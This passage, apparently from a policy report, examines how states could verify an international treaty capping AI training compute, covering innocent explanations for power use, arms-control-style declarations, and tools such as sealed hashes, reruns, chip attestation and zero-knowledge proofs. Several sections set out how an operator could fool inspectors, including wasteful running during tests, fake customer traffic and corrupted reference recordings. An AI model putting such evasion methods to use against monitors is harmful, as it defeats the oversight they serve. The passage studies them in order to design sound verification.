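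If the traffic meter shows 1.9 trillion tokens a day, the launch accounts for 44 of the 50 megawatts. The other six could power about 4,100 H100s, which would need about 23 months to reach 10^26 FLOP, so the site is within the limit in the table. If the traffic accounts for only 20 megawatts, the other 30 could power about 20,700 chips and reach the threshold in under five months. The presumption would not apply, and the company would have to explain what else the site was doing.

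Customers' payments should also rise with the traffic, and the load should usually follow customers' daily and weekly routines. The connections between chips might provide contrary evidence. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a group of chips answering text questions needs to exchange about 85 kilobytes per second with the outside. Training spread across several groups would need about 13 megabytes per second, even after heavy compression. Traffic at the higher rate would defeat the presumption for a text assistant, though a video generation service might have an innocent reason for it.

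A dishonest operator could falsify the signature by making the assistant run wastefully during the inspectors' test. The inspectors might then record three joules per token instead of two. Traffic that seemed to explain all 50 megawatts would account for only about 33, leaving enough power for 11,500 chips and a secret run of about eight months. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that inspectors may struggle to confirm that the code they see is the code the site runs.

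The operator could also invent customers. If the model answered their fake questions, the chips would be doing inference and could not be training at the same time. Sending random data in the right volume would take less computing, and a meter could not distinguish encrypted answers from encrypted noise. Inspectors would need to rerun a random sample of the answers, which could expose customers' secrets.

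### Prepared excuses

The main objection to the list is that a violator can read it and prepare the right records before cheating, which may make those records less useful as evidence. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a site is hiding a training run, and 95 per cent of innocent sites can produce matching traffic records. If only 10 per cent of violators can fake these records, seeing them should lower the observer's estimate to under 3 per cent. If the list raises that share to 60 per cent, the same records should lower the estimate only to about 14 per cent.

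States would know from a list of recognised explanations exactly which records to forge, so the parties need some defence against forgery. States invent excuses even without a list, as the Soviet Union did after the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk.

Corroboration from people the accused does not control is one defence against false explanations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using documents from data-centre suppliers, security cameras and inspections during construction to rule out hidden rooms. With similar checks, a false claim about a product launch would have to match the records of suppliers, customers and payment companies. Corroboration works best when some of the sources are abroad, as Gigabyte was when it matched the serial numbers from Shanghai. It is weak when every witness answers to the accused government, which could order them all to tell the same story.

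Size limits are a stronger defence because they work even when nobody detects the lie. A state that fooled inspectors about six megawatts would still need 23 months to reach the threshold at that site. But a state that hid six megawatts at each of ten sites could reach it in about ten weeks, so the treaty body would have to add up the unexplained power across each country. The limits also become less useful if better algorithms make smaller training runs dangerous.

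Random checks would make a long deception risky. If inspectors examined 5 per cent of accepted explanations each month, a false one would have a 46 per cent chance of being checked within a year. At 20 per cent a month, the chance would be 93 per cent. These figures assume that each month's draw is independent. If inspectors missed half the fakes they examined, the chance of catching one within a year at the 5 per cent rate would fall to 26 per cent.

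The parties could also keep some of the tests secret. Daley suggests a jointly trusted panel that would study possible ways of cheating and publish its conclusions and uncertainty ranges, but not its sensitive methods. If the parties handled the list of innocent explanations this way, a forger would be unsure which details mattered. But an innocent company would also be unsure whether its records were good enough, and a government looking for a pretext could claim that the records had failed a test it was not free to describe.

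Even with these defences, the presumption for commercial inference is still weak at a site where one government controls the operator, the customers and the suppliers. The list is more useful against a careless or pretextual accuser, who would have to say why an agreed innocent explanation did not apply.

### Keeping the list current

AI methods change quickly enough to make a treaty's categories of innocent explanation obsolete. A workload that looks like ordinary inference is less reassuring once developers also use inference to generate training data. Even routine changes can be a problem, because a company that replaced its main model every month might need a new code review each time.

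The Chemical Weapons Convention protects its basic definitions by placing them in an article that, according to the U.S. government, cannot be changed through the simpler procedure for technical amendments. An AI treaty could protect its general rule in the same way and put token rates, size limits and signatures in an annex that is easier to revise.

Scher and colleagues would let the head of the treaty's technical body change computing thresholds and cluster sizes immediately if delay posed a security risk. The change would expire after 30 days unless the executive council approved it, and the United States and China would each have a veto. This would allow a fast response to a new training method, but one government could block a lasting correction that hurt its own companies.

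Daley wants governments, laboratories, chip makers and independent scientists to test monitoring methods together in short, repeated cycles. Seismologists took two decades to prepare the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban, which would be far too slow for AI. Joint tests could show that a category of innocent explanation had become easy to fake, but the two governments would still have to agree to change it.

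The parties would need to decide what happens when a review date passes without agreement. If a category of innocent explanations lapses on that date, either government can make a previously accepted explanation suspicious by refusing to renew the category. If the category continues, a violator keeps an excuse that new methods may have made easy to fake. As a compromise, an expired exemption could become a presumption, and an expired presumption could stay in force with half its old size limit. Honest operators would keep some protection, and both governments would have a reason to finish the review.

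## What could states declare in advance to prevent suspicion?

A declaration is a formal statement to the other parties or a treaty body about facilities, chips or planned activities. It puts the facts on record before anyone becomes suspicious, whereas a list of accepted explanations helps only afterwards. Declarations also simplify disputes. If a satellite finds a large data centre that nobody had to declare, the two sides will argue about what it is for. But if the treaty required the owner's government to declare it, the omission is itself a breach, which the accuser can establish by comparing the satellite photograph with the list of declared sites.

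The omission is also better evidence of a secret training run than the building is. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that a site is hiding a run. If governments fail to declare 60 per cent of sites that hide runs but only 2 per cent of innocent ones, the site's absence from the list raises that chance to 38 per cent, while its presence lowers it to under 1 per cent. Declarations are less useful when honest states fill them in carelessly. If officials leave out 20 per cent of innocent sites, an omission raises the chance to only about 6 per cent.

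### Four systems of notice

| System | What a state reports | When | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet launch agreement (1988) | Date, launch area and impact area for each long-range missile launch | At least 24 hours before | The other government |
| New START (2011–2026) | Numbers, locations and status of nuclear missiles, launchers and bombers | Full data twice a year; most changes within five days | The other government |
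| IAEA Additional Protocol (1997 model text) | Buildings on nuclear sites, fuel-cycle research, exports of special equipment, ten-year plans | Within 180 days, then yearly; exports quarterly | The International Atomic Energy Agency |
| Nuclear test-ban treaty (1996, not in force) | Single chemical explosions of 300 tonnes or more | Before the blast if possible; voluntary | The treaty's technical secretariat |

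The US–Soviet launch-notification agreement (1988) requires the least of states and has the best record. A notice stays valid for four days from the planned date, so a short delay does not require another message. A government launching from a submarine may name just the sea, or a quarter of the ocean, which lets the other side recognise a test without being able to find the submarine. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) found no reported disruption since the agreement began. Russia even notified Washington before it fired its new Oreshnik missile at Ukraine in 2024.

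Other launch-notice arrangements have worked less well. Russia began sending notices under the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary multilateral arrangement, in 2004 but stopped in 2008, complaining that the United States was not complying. The United States began sending its own in 2010. India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to give each other at least 72 hours' notice of ballistic missile tests, but each says the other has missed some. China has a launch-notice agreement with Russia but has resisted one with the United States, citing operational security and the risk of intelligence gathering. However, it notified the United States before testing a long-range missile over the Pacific in 2024, which Alberque and colleagues see as a possible change of attitude.

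A notice also has to reach the people who watch the instruments. Norway notified Russia before launching a research rocket in January 1995, but the message did not reach the radar crews, and Russian officers mistook the rocket for an American missile.

New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, required much more paperwork. The two governments exchanged 25,449 notices between February 2011 and February 2023, or almost six a day, according to State Department figures cited by Yermakov, a Russian arms control researcher. Inspections were far less frequent. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* reported 328 inspections and 19,852 notices, or about 60 notices per inspection.

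Russia stopped sending notices under New START on 28 February 2023, the day it formally told the United States that it was suspending the treaty. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) found without qualification that Russia had broken its duty to notify. The department was much less sure whether Russia had exceeded the treaty's main limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. It thought Russia had probably been close to the limit for much of 2024 and "may have exceeded" it by a small number at times.

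Russia openly stopped sending the notices, arguing that the suspension had released it from the duty. The United States replied that the suspension was legally invalid. States may therefore agree that a notice is missing but disagree about whether that is a breach. The United States responded by withholding its own data and then, from June 2023, its own notices, so both sides knew less. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* recounts.

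The IAEA's Additional Protocol expanded what states declare about their nuclear activities after inspectors discovered in 1991 that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared facilities. More than 140 states have brought an additional protocol into force. Iran had been applying its protocol provisionally but stopped in February 2021.

In August 2004, South Korea made an embarrassing disclosure while preparing its first expanded declaration under the protocol. It told the IAEA that scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium with lasers in 2000 without reporting it. The IAEA's board expressed serious concern, but it noted that the quantities were small and that South Korea had cooperated, and it did not refer the case to the UN Security Council. If a rival had discovered the experiments first, it could have presented them as a weapons programme.

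The test-ban treaty calls for notice of big chemical explosions because a large mining blast can look like a small nuclear test on a seismometer. A useful notice gives the time, place and purpose of the blast, and the amount and type of explosive. Because notice is voluntary, an accuser can't treat a mining country's silence as a violation. For the same reason, the number of notices is a poor measure of compliance.

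### A model declaration for AI

An AI treaty could borrow from all four systems. The figures in this model are illustrative and assume a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

| Subject | What the state files | When |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Number of each type at every site above 1,000 H100-equivalents, and the site's location | At the start, then every six months |
| Ownership | Owner, operator and any customer renting more than a tenth of the site | With the chip inventory |
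| Power | Maximum supply, including generators on the site, and the usual load | With the chip inventory |
| Chip transfers | Serial numbers, sender, receiver and new totals, for 500 chips or more | Within five days |
| Training runs | Site, chips, dates and expected FLOP for any run that may pass the threshold | 30 days before the run |
| Anomalies | Equipment tests, planned outages and large shifts of work between sites | 7 days before, or within 3 days if unplanned |

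A site with 1,000 H100s would need about eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so few sites below the limit matter on their own. But a state could link many of them, so Scher and Thiergart think a treaty might have to cover smaller sites too. They suggest that inspectors start from each country's own report of where its chips are, then count the chips and install cameras to check that they stay there.

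States could report chip transfers on a form copied almost line by line from New START. A U.S. Department of Defense template for reporting changes asks for the type of item, its location, its unique identifier, the total after the change, the date and, if necessary, the reason. Chips, like missiles, have serial numbers that could serve as the identifier, though there are many more chips.

Inventories would also make customs records more useful. Wasil and colleagues propose looking for chip imports far above what a region's declared facilities need. If a country has declared room for 20,000 chips and its companies import 60,000, other governments can ask where the other 40,000 are rather than guess at its intentions. Some might still be in a warehouse, so the six-monthly inventory should include uninstalled stock.

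### Before, during and after a run

If an American laboratory trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed, the run would take about 87 days and pass the threshold on day 29.

Thirty days before the run starts, the United States would file the site, the number of chips, the expected total and a two-week window for the start date. The window is modeled on the four-day validity in the launch agreement, since large clusters often start late and not every delay should be a breach. During the run, it would file the total so far each month and report any interruption longer than two days. It would also file a new estimate if the expected total changed by more than a tenth. Within two weeks of the end, it would report the actual total and whether the laboratory planned to train the model further.

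The treaty must require notice well before a run nears the threshold. If notice were due at 80 per cent of 10^26 FLOP, this laboratory would give its rival less than six days' warning. A laboratory may also start a smaller run and then decide to extend it. The simplest rule would require notice before the start of any run on enough chips to pass the threshold within, say, 90 days, even if the laboratory plans to stop earlier. That would produce many filings about runs that never reach the threshold. Daley argues for accepting some such burden, because a system that detects a run only after somebody has trained and copied the model provides information too late to serve as a warning.

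States should also declare on the form separate totals for the computing that changed the weights and the computing that generated training data. The Chinese laboratory in the earlier example would have entered 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP for the first and 8 × 10^25 FLOP for the second. If the sum triggered the duty to declare, Washington could not later claim that Beijing had concealed the second figure. The parties might still disagree about which total should count towards other limits, but they would do so openly and before the run.

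### What companies already have to report

The European Union's AI Act has the closest existing rule. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model passing 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or of learning that it will. Under the Commission's guidelines, companies should estimate the total before a large training run begins, so some notices should arrive before then. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers took effect a year later. But the Act covers models that companies supply to the European market and exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes, so it would not cover a government's secret training run.

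California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers of these models must publish a report when they release a new one, and must tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. Neither state requires a company to announce a training run beforehand. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

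China requires companies to register some generative AI services with its internet regulator before offering them to the public. That rule depends on what the service does and has no compute threshold.

The 2023 American executive order came closer to the model declaration than any of these. It required companies to report both planned and ongoing training. It also required owners of very large clusters to report each cluster's location and total capacity. The threshold was 10^20 FLOP per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s at peak speed. The Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finalized it when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

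All these filings go to a company's own regulators or to the public. Under a treaty, governments would have to collect them, check them and take responsibility for them when dealing with a rival. European experience with the 10^25 rule could still be useful, because it should show how accurately companies can predict the size of a training run.

### Mistakes in the paperwork

A system with thousands of notices will contain errors, and an accuser can collect them. If one in 500 of the New START notices had been wrong, there would have been about 50 mistakes in 12 years. A government that wanted to leave the treaty could have published a list of 50 violations in which every entry was true.

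The Additional Protocol guards well against this by requiring the IAEA to let a state clarify any question or inconsistency in its declaration before drawing a conclusion. An AI treaty could add a 30-day correction period, during which an error that a state reports itself would not count as a breach. A correction should get less credit if another government has already asked about the same chips, because otherwise a cheating state would wait until somebody noticed before correcting its declaration.

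Tolerances are harder to set. In a country with three million H100s, even a half-per-cent margin on the national chip count would cover 15,000 chips, which could reach 10^26 FLOP in a little over six months. The treaty should therefore excuse counting errors but still require every chip to be accounted for. A company that miscounted by 15,000 would face no penalty if it corrected the number and showed inspectors where the chips were.

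The direction of the errors also matters. If honest mistakes were equally likely to overstate and understate a country's chips, ten understatements in a row would happen only about once in 1,000 times. But honest mistakes may lean towards understatement, because companies that are slow to register new deliveries will always report too few chips, and a fast-growing industry has a lot of new deliveries. A treaty body would need to know which kinds of error are normal before treating a pattern as suspicious.

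### Target lists and trade secrets

A rival could use an inventory of chip locations to choose targets for an attack. Yermakov, a Russian analyst, says that a similar concern was the "final straw" for New START. The treaty required Russia to report where its heavy bombers were while Ukraine was striking Russian airbases, apparently with help from American intelligence. This is one analyst's account, and Moscow had other grievances, including American demands to resume inspections. But it suggests that a state may accept a duty to disclose locations in peacetime and refuse it during a war.

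India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities every year since 1992, despite several crises, under an agreement not to attack those facilities. An AI treaty could attach a similar promise to its inventories, though this might not reassure a government that expected a war over Taiwan.

The inventory would reveal little about the biggest data centres, because they have already been identified in commercial satellite images. The sensitive entries would be smaller sites and those used by armed forces. A state could list these only by province and disclose exact coordinates if a dispute arose, much as the launch agreement lets it name only a quarter of an ocean. But another government that found a building in satellite images could not then tell whether it was already on the list.

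Notice of a run also puts commercial plans at risk by showing competitors when a laboratory's next model is coming and roughly how large it will be. Daley adds that patterns of outages and chip availability could reveal how reliable a country's computing is, which makes the anomaly notices more sensitive than they look. Daley wants the state that supplies the data to be able to check what the treaty body collected, kept and passed on.

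Staged disclosure would reduce the leak. The rival government could learn at once which country was about to begin a run above the threshold. The technical secretariat would hold the run's site and exact size, which the rival would receive after the model's release or after an agreed number of months. The 1991 START treaty is a nuclear precedent for limiting who sees such details. Its annex on notifications (U.S. State Department, *Annex 1 to Notification Protocol START Treaty*) confined certain information to officials who needed it for their duties, and required the parties to agree on what could be released from any additional type of notice before they used it.

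A state could also file the most secret details under seal, to be opened only in a dispute. A cryptographic commitment would show that nobody had changed them since filing. Sealing works for details such as the laboratory's training method, but letting states seal the fact that a run was happening would defeat the purpose of the reference treaty, because the other side would lose its warning.

### States and companies outside the treaty

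A non-party has no duty to declare anything, so an undeclared site on its territory is not a breach. The Hague Code has had this problem from the start. China, Pakistan and North Korea have not joined, and their launches are among those other governments most want to know about. An AI agreement between the United States and China would similarly leave out data centres in Malaysia or the Gulf, even if American or Chinese companies used most of their capacity.

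Each party could agree to declare the sites its companies own or rent abroad, and to report every large shipment of chips to a non-party. The United States already collects some of this information under its export rules. These declarations would add many foreign sites to the inventory without requiring the host country to join the treaty. They would miss a site that a local company owned and rented out through an intermediary. The government whose laboratory was the real customer could then say, perhaps truthfully, that it had not known.

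## How could an accused state prove its innocence without revealing secrets?

An accused state would have to show that the chips other states know about did only permitted work, and that it has no other chips. Researchers have designed several tools for showing the first, and some would reveal little beyond whether the work was permitted. These tools cannot show the second, because logs, meters and mathematical proofs only cover chips that somebody has already identified. A government training a secret model at a hidden site would presumably do only permitted work at its declared sites, so records of permitted work there are almost no evidence about hidden sites.

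*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, divides verification into four checks. The first two are that declared jobs ran as described and that they obeyed the rules. The third is that declared jobs account for all use of known data centres. The fourth is that nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could be used for a violation. A state that wanted to cheat would exploit the weakest check, so the first three cannot make up for a weak fourth.

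### Accounting for 10,000 chips

Suppose a rival accuses a company of carrying out a secret training run at a known site with 10,000 chips over 90 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and achieves 40 per cent of it, so the site could have performed

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is less than a third of the 10^26 FLOP threshold assumed for the reference treaty. But a stricter treaty might set its limit at 10^25, the figure in the European Union's AI Act, or at 10^24, the limit in the draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues.

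The company could clear itself by compute accounting, which means showing that declared, permitted work used so much of the site's capacity that too little was left for a violation. A secret run of 10^25 FLOP would need 32 per cent of the capacity, so the company must account for at least 68 per cent to rule one out. To rule out a run of 10^24 FLOP, it must account for about 97 per cent. Losing the records for ten of the 90 days would leave about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP unexplained, so the defence would still work if the limit were 10^25 FLOP but would fail if it were 10^24.

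These percentages are based on the chips achieving 40 per cent of their peak speed. If a skilled team could reach 50 per cent, the company would have to explain 74 per cent of the chips' time to rule out a 10^25 run. A cautious inspector who assumed the full peak speed would ask it to explain 87 per cent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists estimating achievable speeds as an unsolved problem, so the parties would do well to agree on a figure before anyone makes an accusation.

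A power meter could help check the total if combined with other checks. Kimpson and colleagues used measurements from an older Nvidia chip, the A100, to calculate how much hidden work a power reading could fail to rule out. In the worst case it was 116 per cent of the machine's peak capacity for the declared type of work, so the reading ruled out almost nothing. With the strongest set of extra checks, the figure fell to 5.9 per cent. If that result held at the 10,000-chip site, up to 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP could remain hidden, so the checks could rule out a 10^25 FLOP run but not a 10^24 one. The calculation also assumes that the declared work took place, which the company would have to prove another way.

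### Sealing records before anyone asks

The proof begins with records that the operator can no longer change. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, typically 256 bits long. Altering one character of the file produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. An operator could therefore log each day's jobs in a file, add a random number so that outsiders cannot guess the contents from the hash, and send only the hash to the treaty's secretariat. If a dispute arose two years later, the operator would produce the file, and the secretariat would recompute the hash and compare it with the one it had received.

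A matching hash proves that the file existed on the day of filing and that nobody has altered it since. The file could still be false, but an operator that wanted to lie would have to do so before knowing which day or which chips anyone would ask about. Iraq's 1996 rocket declaration was good evidence for a similar reason.

The operator can also combine hashes in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash covers a million records. The operator can then reveal one record and prove that it belongs to the set by supplying about 20 other hashes, while the remaining records stay secret. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a prototype that commits to an AI computation with such a tree of hashes and then reveals a few randomly chosen entries. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a related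 scheme for arsenals, in which each state commits to its warhead inventory and later answers challenges about selected entries.

An operator's own log may be incomplete. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording traffic at the cables instead. Network taps on every data connection between a cluster and the outside world would hash all the traffic and send the verifier only the hashes, while the operator kept the original traffic. An optical splitter on the verifier's line would give the operator a copy of everything sent over it, so the operator could confirm that only hashes had left the building.

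The verifier could then demand the originals of a random sample of records. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 challenges have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one false record, however much traffic there is in total. The verifier needs fewer challenges when a larger share of the records is false. If a secret run accounted for 32 per cent of the records at the 10,000-chip site, ten challenges would have a 98 per cent chance of including at least one of them. This calculation doesn't cover missing records, so the verifier also needs the compute accounting.

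Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration device in a few months. Their design assumes that guards or sensors watch the building to make sure no cable bypasses the taps. It focuses on data centres that answer customers' questions. It is meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving the site, not to stop the work itself, and it does not cover hidden chips.

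### Running the work again

A sealed record of a job is more convincing if somebody can repeat the job and get the same result. Scher and Thiergart suggested that a verifier could rerun part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trusted. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, develops the idea into a procedure:

1. The verifier chooses some of the sealed records at random.
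2. The operator loads the original data into computers that have no connection to the outside.
3. Those computers check the data against the sealed hashes, run the job again and compare the results.
4. A short answer in an agreed format leaves the room, such as "match" or "no match".
5. The computers' memory is wiped clean.

The verifier does not see the model, the code or the customers' questions. Each side relies on computers it built itself, and their results must agree, so neither has to trust a chip that the other supplied. Cankaya's design goal is for the system to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent, but nobody has built such a system.

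Inspectors who rerun a computation can get a slightly different answer even if the accused state reported its work truthfully. Computers round numbers as they go, so the order of addition matters. With three significant figures, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00, because each sum rounds back down, but adding the two small numbers first gives 1.01. AI chips do billions of such additions in an order that depends on how the operator has arranged the hardware and software. If inspectors accepted approximate matches to allow for this, they would also give states some room to cheat.

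MIRI's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software can predict and reproduce these rounding decisions. According to MIRI's summary of the work, an inspector who knows the details of the operator's setup can then reproduce the inference output exactly, even on a different kind of chip. An honest operator would benefit as much as the inspector, because an exact match leaves no discrepancy to dispute.

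The same approach can show how a model was trained, which researchers call proof of learning or proof of training data. During training, the operator regularly saves snapshots of the weights and seals them, together with the code and the training data in the order the model received it. The verifier picks a snapshot at random and reruns the next stretch of training with the declared code and data. If the result matches the next snapshot, it supports the operator's account of that stretch. Enough successful checks would support the operator's claims about the size of the run and whether it started from scratch or from an existing model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists detecting code and data designed to fool a partial rerun as an open problem.

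### Letting the chip vouch for its work

Rerunning work takes time and a secure room. With hardware attestation, the chip itself would provide the evidence instead. The manufacturer stores a secret key in the chip. When the chip loads a program in a protected mode, it calculates the program's hash and signs it with the key. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's public records and learns which program the chip loaded, without seeing the data. Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell chips already offer a commercial version, called confidential computing.

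A pilot with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model tested attestation outside a laboratory. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) says the pilot's report cited Nvidia measurements that put the extra computing at under 5 per cent, and found that legal agreements and code review were the main expense. Some of Google's code remained proprietary, so the reviewers could not inspect all of it, which the outside body involved, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, accepted. Google's own services also signed and checked the attestation. An auditor working with a company might tolerate that, but it would make the attestation useless to a government that suspected Google.

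The technology is also limited in scale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes it as better suited to small jobs on a single chip than to a whole frontier training run. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote in October 2025 that it worked at limited scale for low-sensitivity tasks, and that a system fit for state secrets might take a few years of intense effort to build.

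The deeper difficulty is that both states would have to trust the chip's manufacturer. China would have to believe that an American company had not kept a copy of the keys or built in a backdoor, and it has already accused Nvidia of something similar over the H20. The United States would have the same worry about a Huawei chip. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of ways to check a chip for hidden tampering, which concluded that no single method is good enough against a highly capable opponent. Their own design therefore avoids any processor that both sides have to trust.

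### Proof without disclosure

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true while revealing nothing else, as *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) explains. To prove an AI computation, the operator commits to the model's weights with a hash. Software then translates the calculation into a large set of equations that hold only if every step was correct. The verifier sends random challenges, and the operator answers with a few numbers that satisfy the equations at the chosen points. A false calculation would almost certainly fail. The operator mixes random values into the answers so that they reveal nothing about the weights.

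*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) groups existing systems by what they certify. Proofs of inference show that a particular model produced a particular output. Proofs of training show that the operator carried out each update correctly on the data it had committed to, and software can combine the proofs for all the steps into a single certificate for the run. Another kind of proof, which takes less computation, certifies one property of the training. For example, it can show that the finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs an auditor chose, and the computation needed does not grow with the length of the run.

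The main drawback of full proofs is how much computing they require. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* puts the proving time for a model with billions of weights at hundreds of seconds per query. At 300 seconds each, one machine could certify 288 answers a day. Cankaya therefore treats zero-knowledge proofs as a second option that would replace reruns if the proofs mature.

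A proof also covers only the exact statement it was built for. A certificate that a company trained a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would not show what its chips did for the rest of the quarter. The company would still need the compute accounting, with proofs replacing reruns as evidence that the declared jobs were real.

Even a zero-knowledge system reveals something in practice. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for proving the answers of commercial AI services, lists what it leaks: the length of each answer and of the model's hidden reasoning, the timing of responses, the dates of model updates and a log of outages. Customers of such services can already see some of this. The design conceals the total number of requests and which machine handled each one. But a military data centre's outage log might be too sensitive to reveal.

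### Warheads behind an information barrier

Nuclear inspectors have struggled with the same problem for decades. To verify that a state is dismantling real warheads and not dummies, they must confirm that an object is a warhead without learning its design. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes the American laboratories' main approach, template verification, and the device that protects the secrets, called an information barrier. A detector measures a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, and a sealed box stores the readings. The box then compares other objects with this template and shows the inspector only whether they match, for example with a green or red light.

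Each side has reason to distrust the information barrier. The host fears that it will leak the readings, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to show a pass. *Developing an intrinsically secure information barrier for arms control verification*, by Padilla, Siefert and colleagues, says the crux of the problem is the difficulty of building a barrier that can be authenticated. One response is to do without electronics. The Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* quotes a proposal by R. Scott Kemp and colleagues for a physical measurement that would confirm an object's structure and composition without revealing either, and without relying on software.

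*Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) judges methods of authenticating warheads by whether they accept real warheads, reject fakes and keep the design secret. It notes that worry about leaks had kept states from using such methods for more than fifty years. This precedent is discouraging for AI because the physics was mostly adequate, but states lacked a device that both rivals could trust.

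Computing is easier to verify than warheads in one respect, because data can be copied and warheads cannot. Two governments can each rerun the same job on their own machines and compare the results. However, a warhead inspector has to answer only one question about one object, while a data centre inspector has to check millions of jobs and account for the hours between them.

Managed access is the lowest-tech alternative. At the accused company's site, the host might cover screens and labels that have nothing to do with the treaty, while inspectors picked racks at random, counted chips, read serial numbers and checked that the chips worked. Scher and Thiergart think such inspections could begin immediately if governments agreed. Baker notes that some nuclear treaties made inspection easier by requiring states to display certain weapons, sometimes by opening a building's roof so that satellites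 could see inside. A managed-access inspection can establish how many chips a site has, but inspectors would need records or reruns of past work to learn what the chips had computed. Even with the screens covered, inspectors would see the building's layout and meet some of its staff.

### Measuring the leak

All these tools aim at a property Daley calls "filterability". A monitoring channel is filterable if the answer about compliance can be separated from everything else, and if the inspected state can check what the other side collected, kept and passed on. A promise by inspectors to ignore what they happen to see would not qualify. The optical splitter in Cankaya and colleagues' design illustrates the second requirement, because the operator can check for itself what left the building.

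Daley wants a technical body to specify what each mechanism reveals beyond whether a state is complying, and then to test how much leaks when someone asks many questions or combines the answers with other data. Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six bounded verification tasks, but calls it conjecture that a whole treaty system could limit leakage against a hostile state.

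*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes a prototype in which an AI auditor works inside a protected area of a computer, reads confidential code and answers a limited number of questions about it. The limit caps the leak at about 80 bits per session, the information in 80 yes-or-no answers. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 16 trillion bits, so nobody could steal one this way. But one bit is enough to confirm that a laboratory uses a particular training method. Daily sessions for a year could also leak about 29,000 bits, or a page or two of text, so a treaty would need to limit the total number of questions as well as the number in each session.

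### What could a state use today?

If a government were accused tomorrow, it could seal its records and admit inspectors. Most of the other tools would need more work.

| Tool | What the other side learns | What has to be trusted | Stage in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed records | Number and timing of records | The hash function; honest entries | Deployable |
| Managed access | Chip numbers, building layout | Inspectors; the host's cooperation | Deployable with consent |
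| Hardware attestation | Which program ran | Chip maker and its keys | In commercial use for small, less sensitive jobs |
| Rerunning samples | Match or no match | Secure room; each side's own computers | Exact reruns of inference demonstrated; joint facility not built |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The proven statement, plus timing and size | The mathematics and the software | Prototypes, too slow for general use |
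| Proof of training data | Whether sampled stretches match | Same as for reruns | Research proposal |
| Network taps | Hashes of traffic | Guards on the building and cables | Design only |
| Compute accounting | Share of capacity explained | Agreed speeds; all of the records | Proposal that depends on the other tools |

The field is growing but still small. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that just over 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without full access to them.

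*Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends six layers of verification rather than any single tool: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer, once complete, is meant to verify compliance on its own, so the others could still work if one failed. Baker and colleagues expect that a capable state could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The three that rely on people could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government.

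### Missing records and old accusations

A company may be unable to prove its innocence because it did not keep the evidence. A hash can only verify a file that still exists, and Cankaya and colleagues accept that an operator would have to store everything the taps had hashed for as long as it might need to defend itself. They estimate that each token a chatbot writes is sent with about 200 bytes of accompanying data. A service writing a trillion tokens a day would generate some 200 terabytes daily, or 18 petabytes over 90 days, before compression. A large company could afford the storage, but privacy law might require it to delete the customer conversations it was keeping.

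Nobody can seal a record retroactively, so if a treaty took effect in January and a rival made an accusation in March about the previous autumn, the company would have only ordinary business logs, which it could have edited. A sensible treaty would set a start date for record-keeping and treat claims about earlier periods as impossible to prove or disprove. It should also set how long companies must keep records, so that an accuser cannot wait until the records have expired.

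Corrupted reference recordings of permitted work can be worse than missing ones. When some were missing, Kimpson's monitor raised constant alarms, which made the fault obvious. Recordings that the operator had corrupted could make the monitor fail to detect training. The verifier therefore has to supervise how the recordings are made as well as how they are used.

### Chips that nobody has declared

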